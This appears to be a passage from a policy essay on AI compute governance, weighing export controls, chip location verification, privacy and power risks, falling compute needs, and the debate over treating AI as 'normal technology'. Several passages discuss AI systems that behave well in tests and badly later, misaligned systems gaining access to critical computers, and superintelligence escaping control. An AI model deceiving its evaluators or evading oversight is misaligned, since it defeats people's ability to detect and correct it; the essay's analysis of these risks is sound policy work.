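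Officials rely on nationality partly because they cannot see intentions. Licences to sell chips to China require sellers to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. But buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and China's policy of combining civilian and military development makes the two harder to distinguish. A rule based on country is simpler to enforce, and it may be an acceptable proxy for intentions when the risk is misuse, although it restrains careful Chinese researchers too.

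One argument that the controls reduce danger is that if fewer states can build the most capable systems, fewer can misuse them or cut corners in building them. A secure lead might also let the leading companies pause to test a model without fear that China will overtake them. And a country that controls access to chips can offer that access to others in return for accepting common rules, which is the main incentive in Belfield's plan. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is sceptical of domestic compute governance but judges that the controls have worked reasonably well and seem to have weakened China's ability to maintain a leading AI industry.

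The opposing argument is that the controls intensify the race. Ball thinks they led China to redouble its investment in chips and will stop working once it can make leading chips itself. Sastry and colleagues list other side effects, including higher international tension, lost revenue for chip companies in democracies, and the impression that the controls target researchers for their background. Chinese officials describe the policy as hostile. In November, *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos* (Erlich, 2026) reported that Beijing had called the new American rule on chip exports to five countries economic coercion. A government that expects a rival to keep it permanently behind has good reason to hurry and little reason to admit inspectors.

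Neither argument is decisive. China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began in 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of its effort. The argument from a secure lead has a larger gap, because the controls do not require the leaders to use their lead to work on safety. If two American companies are racing each other, being far ahead of China gives neither of them time to pause.

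It is also unclear which danger the controls are supposed to prevent. Ball reports that even some leading supporters of the controls accept that China will still be able to develop frontier models. These supporters want to stop China from using AI widely throughout its economy, which takes far more chips than developing one model. This weakens the case for the controls based on misuse and misalignment, since a single dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining benefit is mainly an advantage in economic and military competition, and someone worried about structural risk may see that competition as the danger.

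The controls have also spread to parties not accused of any wrongdoing. According to Ball, the policy began as a "small yard, high fence" around a narrow range of products. About two years later, the government had decided that keeping those controls effective required regulating large data centres and advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration dropped that global rule, but its own rule of November 2026 also applies in countries that are not adversaries.

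Export controls may still be justified as national security policy, but they are a poor example of a measure that reduces AI risk in general unless the exporting country also accepts limits. Belfield's plan includes such limits. A domestic developer that refused oversight would lose permission to accumulate large numbers of chips, just as a foreign state without approved regulation would lose its chip imports. This would partly answer the complaint that only rivals have to accept limits.

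### Privacy and leaked secrets

Even people who agree on the target may object to the powers needed to reach it. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour compute governance, call it a "double-edged sword" that could also threaten civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. They discuss at length the dangers of losing privacy, leaking sensitive information, and concentrating power.

Monitoring computation can intrude on privacy by revealing a great deal about people, who now use computers in almost every part of their lives. The proposed safeguard is to exempt ordinary computers and small amounts of AI computing from monitoring. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced worldwide in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres. The American order of 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers at the level of 10²⁶ operations to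 train a model. At early 2024 prices, that much cloud computing would have cost at least $100 million, so a private individual would not reach the threshold by accident.

This is a good safeguard for consumers, as long as the thresholds keep pace with the industry. It protects users of a large cloud service less well, because their data may pass through the machines that a regulator wants to monitor. The danger therefore depends on what the monitoring records. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies to critics that location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal what model the chip was training or what data it was processing. It adds that chip companies already collect more intrusive information about their customers. This is a convincing defence of location checks, but it would not cover a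 later law that used the same chips to inspect workloads.

Leaks are harder to prevent. A regulator that received reports from every leading developer would know more about the state of AI than any one of them. Sastry and colleagues think this would make it an unusually attractive target for spies, and that even an employee who left the regulator for a competing firm could take secrets along. A reporting rule meant to reduce danger could therefore add to it if a leak helped less cautious developers catch up.

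Their safeguards are to collect only what is necessary, restrict who can see it and use secure channels. These are ordinary precautions, and well-defended agencies have lost secrets despite them. A better solution would be technology that shows the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, so that the agency has no other details to leak. Most of that technology is not ready.

### Who controls the controllers

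The third danger is concentrated power. A government that decides who may use large amounts of computing power could favour its supporters or weaken its critics, and big companies could lobby it to keep out competitors. Spreading the decision among several parties does not fully solve this. If a large training run needs approval from a regulator, an auditor and an international body, none of them can authorise it alone, but any of them can block it. Sastry and colleagues note that so many vetoes may block useful research as well as dangerous research.

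They recommend legal safeguards: public consultation before new rules, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors within the agency, review by courts, and regular public reports. They would also use controls on compute only to prevent harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and would review the controls at least once a year. These measures would make abuse harder in a country with independent courts, but they offer little protection where the government controls the courts.

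They can also give way under pressure in a democracy. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department issued its 132-page November rule without advance notice or public comment, citing a 2018 export control law. There is a reasonable case for speed, since companies could use a consultation period to ship or stockpile chips. But agencies could give the same reason for almost every future export rule. For consultation to protect anyone, the law has to say when an agency may skip it and has to require a review soon afterwards.

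Better engineering can't remove the political problem either. Ansari concluded that the hardware mechanisms offering the strongest verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections. Some of these objections are unavoidable, because perfect privacy and perfect verification cannot coexist. The rest concern sovereignty. If chips could be disabled remotely, a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would have power over computers everywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

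Ansari cites a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to require approval for some training runs from all or most of a fixed group of governments. This would prevent one state from acting alone, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Verification built into hardware was the only instrument in the previous section that helped against every source of risk without a clear drawback. It is also among the instruments that governments and companies are most likely to resist, so helping against many sources of risk does not guarantee wide support.

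Ball objects more specifically to chips that examine the computations running on them. Such chips could detect malicious uses of AI, and would free the developers of openly published models from a monitoring duty they cannot carry out. But they would contain at least a security weakness required by law, and at worst a "backdoor" through which the government could watch all AI computing. Ball points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through the access that the law requires for police wiretaps. The chips could also drive some users to an underground market for uncontrolled machines.

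The strength of this objection depends on the mechanism. It applies directly to chips that inspect their users' work or shut down on a remote order, and much less to chips that only respond to a timed signal, although careless software could still add a weakness to those. A law could allow location checks while prohibiting inspection and remote shutdown. That would satisfy many civil libertarians and most people who only want to stop smuggling, but not anyone who wants to be able to halt a dangerous training run.

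### Countries with little computing power

Most countries don't make advanced chips or own many of them, and they have little influence over the rules. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on the "Compute South", where countries are less able to shape how AI systems develop, and the "Compute Desert", where countries have few prospects of using compute governance. Other researchers report complaints about "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

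Brazil is one of the five countries to which the November rule restricts exports of advanced chips. According to Johnson, the Commerce Secretary determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian trading hubs without explanation, and guesses that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém. The American government may well have good evidence that it cannot publish, but Brazilians cannot tell whether it does.

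The safeguards described above do little for such countries, because consultation, inspectors and courts mainly protect people inside the state that makes the rules. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that preferring countries with strong institutions, so as to prevent smuggling, would send fewer chips to poorer ones. They discuss redistributing computing power as a remedy. Belfield would have an international agency share research and access as well as carry out inspections. This would help, but the countries that control the chips could withdraw the benefit.

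A more radical answer is to let users share in the decisions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for long periods. In these communities, most of the people affected by the rules could help change them, and the monitors answered to the users. An export licensing system has neither feature. These principles suit a public computing centre shared by universities better than a dispute between armed states, but a chip registry could borrow from them by giving importing countries a vote on its rules and the right to challenge a listing.

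### Agreement without a shared reason

A defender of broad measures can reply that people rarely share reasons for a law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people accept a rule or decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, people can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, some out of duty to other living things and others because the species may yield a medicine. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers focused on present harms and those focused on long-term dangers cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

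The Chip Security Act, for example, has supporters with different concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports it, and its parent organisation is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports it as part of a contest with China. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents it as a basis for "trusted trade" with American partners. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that its sponsors include Republicans and Democrats. Some of the latest momentum has little to do with any theory of AI risk, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects it to a scandal at Nvidia.

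These supporters have different reasons for backing the act, but they share an immediate target: whoever smuggles chips to China. Their agreement is therefore much more stable than agreement on "compute governance" as a whole, where supporters also disagree about whom to target. The shared target also makes the act narrower than its list of supporters suggests, since none of them is using it to restrain a leading American developer.

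Even so, the reasons may start to matter again once officials apply the law, partly because it gives them discretion. The Atlantic Council praises the act for not prescribing a particular technology. Such loose wording makes a bill easier to pass, but it leaves the Commerce Department to decide what the law is for. Supporters who want trade to flow will prefer the lightest check that works, while those who want a complete count of the world's chips will ask for the strictest.

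A shortage of staff has a similar effect. Ball describes BIS as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. If it can investigate only some of its leads, it must choose between, say, a reseller with links to the Chinese military and a huge data centre whose owner keeps poor records. Someone worried about misuse would start with the reseller, while someone worried about misalignment would start with the data centre.

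The supporters may also disagree about whether the law has worked. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large smuggling rings. By that standard, a law that halved smuggling would be a success. The interviewer compares the estimated total smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to the contents of one or two leading AI supercomputers. Half that total could still be enough for a very large training run, so someone who wants a reliable halt might call the same result a failure.

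Bargaining strains the agreement further. When the American government began allowing some chip sales to China for a fee, people who saw the controls as leverage in trade could accept the deal, but the fee did nothing for those who wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

An incompletely theorized agreement, in which groups support the same measure for different reasons, is most likely to last when the law names the target, the trigger and the limits of the power it creates, because officials then seldom need to ask why it was passed. A fixed review date also helps, because each group can withdraw its support if the measure has become something it did not agree to. Before voting on a chip registry, its supporters would have to settle who keeps it, who may read it and whether it can ever be used to shut down a chip, and some would probably leave the coalition at that point.

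## Whether compute governance stays useful as less computing power is needed

Chip registries, export controls, inspections and orders to halt can work only while dangerous AI systems need large amounts of scarce, traceable hardware. If someone could build or run such a system on a few ordinary chips, a registry would not list the chips, sellers would not turn the buyer away, and inspectors would have nothing to find. Protection against misuse, accidents, misalignment and a race between states would weaken at the same time.

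Choosing a measure that helps under several framings protects a government against misjudging which source of risk dominates, but not against misjudging how long hardware will remain a bottleneck. The chip restriction in the invented example scored 6, 4 and 6 under three framings. If there is only an even chance that hardware stays a bottleneck, each score should be roughly halved, and helping under a further framing would not make the bottleneck more likely to last. Barnett and Scher, whose Off Switch relies on that bottleneck, acknowledge that frontier training may not always take thousands of advanced chips.

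### How fast the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer calculations, through better algorithms, data and training methods. If the improvement is steady, the requirement follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

If the number of operations needed to train a model with a particular capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³, in five years. It would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ after just over two years. The cost in money falls faster, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, which would turn a threefold annual saving into nearly a fourfold one.

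The threefold estimate is older. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates and arrived at a factor of about 2.5. Anson Ho's best guess is 10, published in February in *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The table shows what these two figures imply for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

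| Yearly fall (g) | Basis | Operations after five years | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Tadepalli, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, central | 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 7.5 | Tadepalli, high end | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |
| 2 | Ho, low end | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 10 | Ho, best guess | 10²¹ | 1 year |
| 50 | Ho, high end | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 months |

The two central annual figures differ by a factor of four, which compounds to a factor of about a thousand after five years. Part of the gap arises because they measure different things. Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Ho's guess is about training, and it includes gains from better data and from the extra training that turns a raw model into a useful one.

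The rest is uncertainty. The error bars on the estimates Ho collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and Ho says one of Ho's own papers may have overstated growth by a factor of up to nine because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by tracking whichever model reaches a given test score with the least compute. The bottom row of the table is unlikely to prove accurate, since few trends that steep last five years.

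Even the 2.5-fold rate would change what a small owner can do. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips is about the size at which the one-megawatt registry threshold would apply. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, the cluster would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After five years at that rate of improvement, 10²⁴ operations would achieve the same result, and the cluster could finish in a month.

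### Old capabilities spread while the leaders move on

Greater efficiency also helps the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

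They illustrate this with a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm, and an individual. At first none can build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the leading company becomes able to, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual, but by then the leading company can build much more capable models. Rising budgets widen the lead. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain, that is like having 12.5 times as much compute each year for the leaders, against 2.5 times for someone whose budget stays the same.

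The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a bigger digit-reading model, and latecomers catch up.

The access effect may be weaker than the formula implies, because g may depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. The transformer's advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for someone limited to 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with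 8 months in the usual estimate.

If that pattern holds, limits on compute are more robust than they seem, because small developers gain less from new methods and a cap on large runs would also slow the measured gains. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

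Small developers can benefit from copying larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI adds that companies behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for the leaders and skip many of the expensive experiments. These companies therefore get a higher g than they could alone, as long as there are leaders to copy.

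### Which protection fades first

The access and performance effects suggest an order in which compute controls will lose their usefulness. Protection against criminals should fade first, because a criminal needs a fixed capability, such as enough skill to break into a hospital's network, and the compute needed for that keeps falling. Someone with a hundredth of the compute used to train the first such model could train an equivalent after five years if g is 2.5, or after two if g is 10. Protection against accidents should fade next, as more developers reach the level at which a careless release does serious damage and a regulator has to examine them all. Controls should stay useful longest against misalignment and the race between leading powers, which look like problems of the frontier, where the largest projects will keep needing huge numbers of chips.

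The evidence supports the first step, though the decay has been faster than the formula predicts. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Grok 4 scored 147.4 when it was released in July 2025, after training that used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 with 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 120 times fewer. Comparing with Grok 4 makes the drop look larger, because GPT-5 scored higher than either model with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Still, the European threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the original GPT-4 from 2023 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 20 points higher.

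DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and a criminal who downloads a model needs no training compute. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

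AI capabilities now become downloadable within months of reaching the frontier, and publishing a model's weights can end in a day a restriction that compute limits might have preserved for years. In general ability, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. For hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for October was 6 to 7 months.

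In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model for hacking, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. But polls of American adults in June and September, described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss attacks on companies or governments.

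Some kinds of misuse never required large-scale compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is 100,000 times what AlphaFold took, so it would not cover tools of that size.

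Misalignment fits the order less well. If the danger always lies with the newest and largest system, watching a few companies will keep working. But a system might become uncontrollable at some fixed level of capability. The ability to build one would then spread as the ability to misuse one does, but starting later. Pilz and colleagues accept this. Even if every leading developer recognised the danger and held back, falling costs would make it more likely that somebody else eventually built one.

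Automated research could make this happen suddenly. An AI system that does AI research can raise g without a large training run. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Anything above 2 is enough for acceleration to sustain itself, provided AI also takes over new research tasks fast enough. With chips and staff held fixed, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which might prevent the acceleration. If it did occur, thresholds could quickly stop working against misalignment, perhaps before governments noticed that g was rising.

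Thousands of automated researchers would need a great deal of hardware, so anyone tracking chips would easily notice them, even though a count of training runs would miss them. Training runs already account for only part of the leading companies' compute use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models. At the companies Epoch AI has examined, final training runs are a small part of the research share. The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than raw computing capacity, by 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6. To know what the leading companies are doing, a regulator will increasingly have to monitor how they run their models,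 which is more intrusive than asking for the size of a training run.

Among measures against structural risk, controls on the dominant companies should last, because a few companies still own most of the hardware. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An agreement between rival states is more fragile, because each has to trust that the other has no secret cluster large enough to matter, and that size shrinks as less computing power is needed. Verification may therefore lose its effectiveness nearly as early as protection against misuse does, even while the largest companies remain easy to find.

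### Untracked chips and new suppliers

The amount of compute outside the largest owners' hands can also grow while their share rises. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The five largest owners' share rose over the same period, but the remaining 29% of the larger stock is still far more hardware than the 37% they did not own in early 2024. Barnett argues that the absolute quantity of untracked chips could undermine a restriction, whatever their share of the total, because one large hidden cluster may be enough.

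Smuggling adds to that quantity, and smuggled chips are especially hard to recover because they leave few of the financial and shipping records that investigators use. Each chip also becomes more useful as efficiency improves. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, 10,000 smuggled chips could do in two years what would take 62,500 today. Their combined capability would therefore grow even if a government kept their number constant.

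New suppliers would weaken compute governance in a different way. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than chips already sold, as long as production stays concentrated. But Epoch AI's ownership data already includes chips from China's Huawei as well as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. If China produced chips on a large scale, other countries could no longer limit access to chips by refusing to sell them. Chinese data centres would be no harder to see from above, but only the Chinese government could say how many chips had left the country's factories. Export controls would become much less effective, but a treaty that included China could still work.

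The obvious response to falling compute requirements is to lower the thresholds. If g is 2.5, a rule that starts at 10²⁵ operations has to start at about 10²³ five years later to cover the same capability. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the legal limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests distributed training. Each of these measures extends oversight to more ordinary computing, so exempting small projects protects privacy less each time the limits are lowered.

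### What the bought time is worth

Supporters of compute governance can accept all this and still argue that a temporary measure may be worth having. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people a "critical period" in which society can prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

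By the formula's rough estimate, limiting a developer to a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have delays it by about two and a half years if g is 2.5, one year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 50. The delay applies only to people who train their own models, so most of it disappears where open-weight models are a few months behind.

The delay from compute governance is only useful if somebody uses it to prepare. A company with the most capable model can search for security flaws and fix them before weaker models can find them. But the Firefox attacks exploited flaws that the developers had already fixed, in the gap before users received the update, so the delay is wasted if defences arrive late. In other areas, extra time may help little. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Where attackers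 have such an advantage, governments would have to use the time to restrict materials and equipment, or to make society more resilient in other ways.

To reduce the risk of misalignment, researchers have to use the extra time to gain knowledge, which Barnett and Scher think might take decades. Even if computing needs fell only 1.5-fold a year, the lowest rate in Tadepalli's range, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations would require about 3 × 10²² after 20 years. Barnett therefore says that restraint for more than a few months would probably require limits on AI research as well as on chips. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly, and a secret programme would be harder to staff because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and interviews would be pointless if AI did the research. A ban on research is also a far more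 drastic policy than a chip registry, and many supporters of the registry would oppose it.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because some losses are permanent. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and efficiency gains and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Acting early also matters for people who want much less than a halt. Even if chip companies start work now, secure verification hardware may not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the computing needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would by then take 160 to 1,600 times fewer, so the new hardware would have to monitor much smaller clusters than it was meant for.

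## Measures beyond compute that help, do nothing or do harm under rival views

Restrictions on computing power become less effective each year, so reducing risk will increasingly require other measures. Most of these depend less on hardware than on a view of what AI will become, and a measure that suits one view can be useless or harmful if another is right.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic intervention. They accept that they could be wrong. The rival view expects a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe, see planning for both views as a central dilemma of AI policy because "defenses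 against one set of risks might make the other worse".

People who fear a superintelligence want few AI projects under tight central control, so that governments can watch them all. That concentration is part of the danger to those who worry about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar or exploitation, and they want defenders everywhere to have powerful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They propose robustness as the principle instead, meaning that governments should prefer policies that at least do no harm if the view behind them is wrong.

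They also again demand that a government justify any restriction on freedom, so requiring a licence has to meet a higher standard than giving a research grant, even if both would reduce risk equally. People who expect an AI takeover can object that leaving developers free also imposes a risk on others without their consent.

### Four kinds of resilience policy

Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Precaution requires knowing the dangers in advance, and liability works only when someone can trace the cause of a harm. Resilience can help against a shock that nobody predicted. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

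| Group | Examples | If the normal-technology view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, expert officials, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Direct protections | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helps |
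| Spreading power | Open model releases, competition between companies, several regulators instead of one | May make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. That phrase is too strong if "regret" has the technical meaning used in minimax regret, because a free press would do little to stop a runaway system, and a government that had spent its whole budget on supporting the press would regret it. Their actual claim is the weaker one that these policies do no harm under either view.

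Even that is doubtful for one measure in the third group, which is encouraging defenders, such as software companies, to adopt AI. If the defenders' systems are misaligned, wider adoption gives those systems more access to important computers.

For the fourth group, they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls, licences for building or distributing models, and bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies cannot last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost is small for a state. As costs fall further, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce them.

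They also think nonproliferation would do harm while it lasted. If only a few companies offer powerful models, many applications will rely on the same ones, and a single flaw will expose them all. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping AI from its enemies may also have no other defence when someone steals a model. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

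They would rather put defences at the point where an attack meets its target. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the fraud lies in what the attacker does with the email. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment hinder bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

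This is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone. It is a weaker argument against combining nonproliferation with other defences, since a government can both control dangerous materials and delay the release of a model that helps people design pathogens.

Concentration can also be useful in an emergency. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack. That would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is fair, but a bad government could also abuse those few banks more easily.

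### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI is changing employment slowly, but thinks its dangers are different because abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. On Thompson's view, this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan find the proposal vague and suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

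- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the more justification it needs. An emergency order against releasing a model could have all three, while an ordinary law requiring incident reports would have at most a mild form of the second. The marks do not determine how much justification a possible catastrophe provides, and Thompson disagrees on that question.

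The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive decisions rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear nonproliferation has been easier to enforce, but it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it depended on enriched uranium being hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for building new frontier systems, though not for running a model that anyone can download.

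Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why governments neglect resilience raises a problem for their own case. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and budgets, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. A restriction may need only a presidential order. If the American government is too weak to organise resilience, rejecting restrictions could leave it with neither. They reply that the government has to repair ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses.

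### When there is no recovery

Resilience helps only if society survives the shock. Todd describes losing control of sufficiently powerful AI as a mistake that "can only be made once", and preparing for recovery would not help after that.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against criminals to work against misaligned systems too. They also argue that companies will not give an important job to a system that has failed at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly later, as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the system's internals.

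The AI Futures Project answers that ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that a superintelligence would break. Defenders assume that their own tools are not working against them, that the attacker has limited resources, and that hackers cannot overturn the legal order. Intelligence agencies cannot make these assumptions, so besides keeping intruders out, they worry about whether their own staff are loyal, just as AI developers would have to worry about whether their systems are aligned.

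The disagreement depends on whether AI systems will become much more capable than people assisted by AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If they are wrong, the "no regret" policies may not protect anyone from the worst outcome, and the policies that spread power could make it more likely. Resilience would matter more in a gradual catastrophe, which *Misalignment or misuse?* also considers. There, a series of disruptions weakens one part of society after another until the weakened parts fail together, so each repair makes the final collapse less likely.

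Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question, and contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent, and recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed COVID-19 because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, as the group partly acknowledges by mentioning the comet scare of 1910, but uncertainty about whether a danger is real is still a poor reason to ignore it.

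The two policies can also be used in sequence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", and would restrict access to abilities that favour attackers while defenders strengthen their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this, since evaluations before release could give defenders time.

Fear of superintelligence does not always lead people to support concentrated power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan tries to avoid the tension between the two kinds of defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called inescapable. It would be hard to carry out because each additional company or country would also have to slow down.

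### How the predictions look in late 2026

The choice between these policies depends partly on forecasts, so the forecasts' accuracy so far matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's best prediction so far is about work. Thompson, who criticizes them on other points, agreed in 2026 that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

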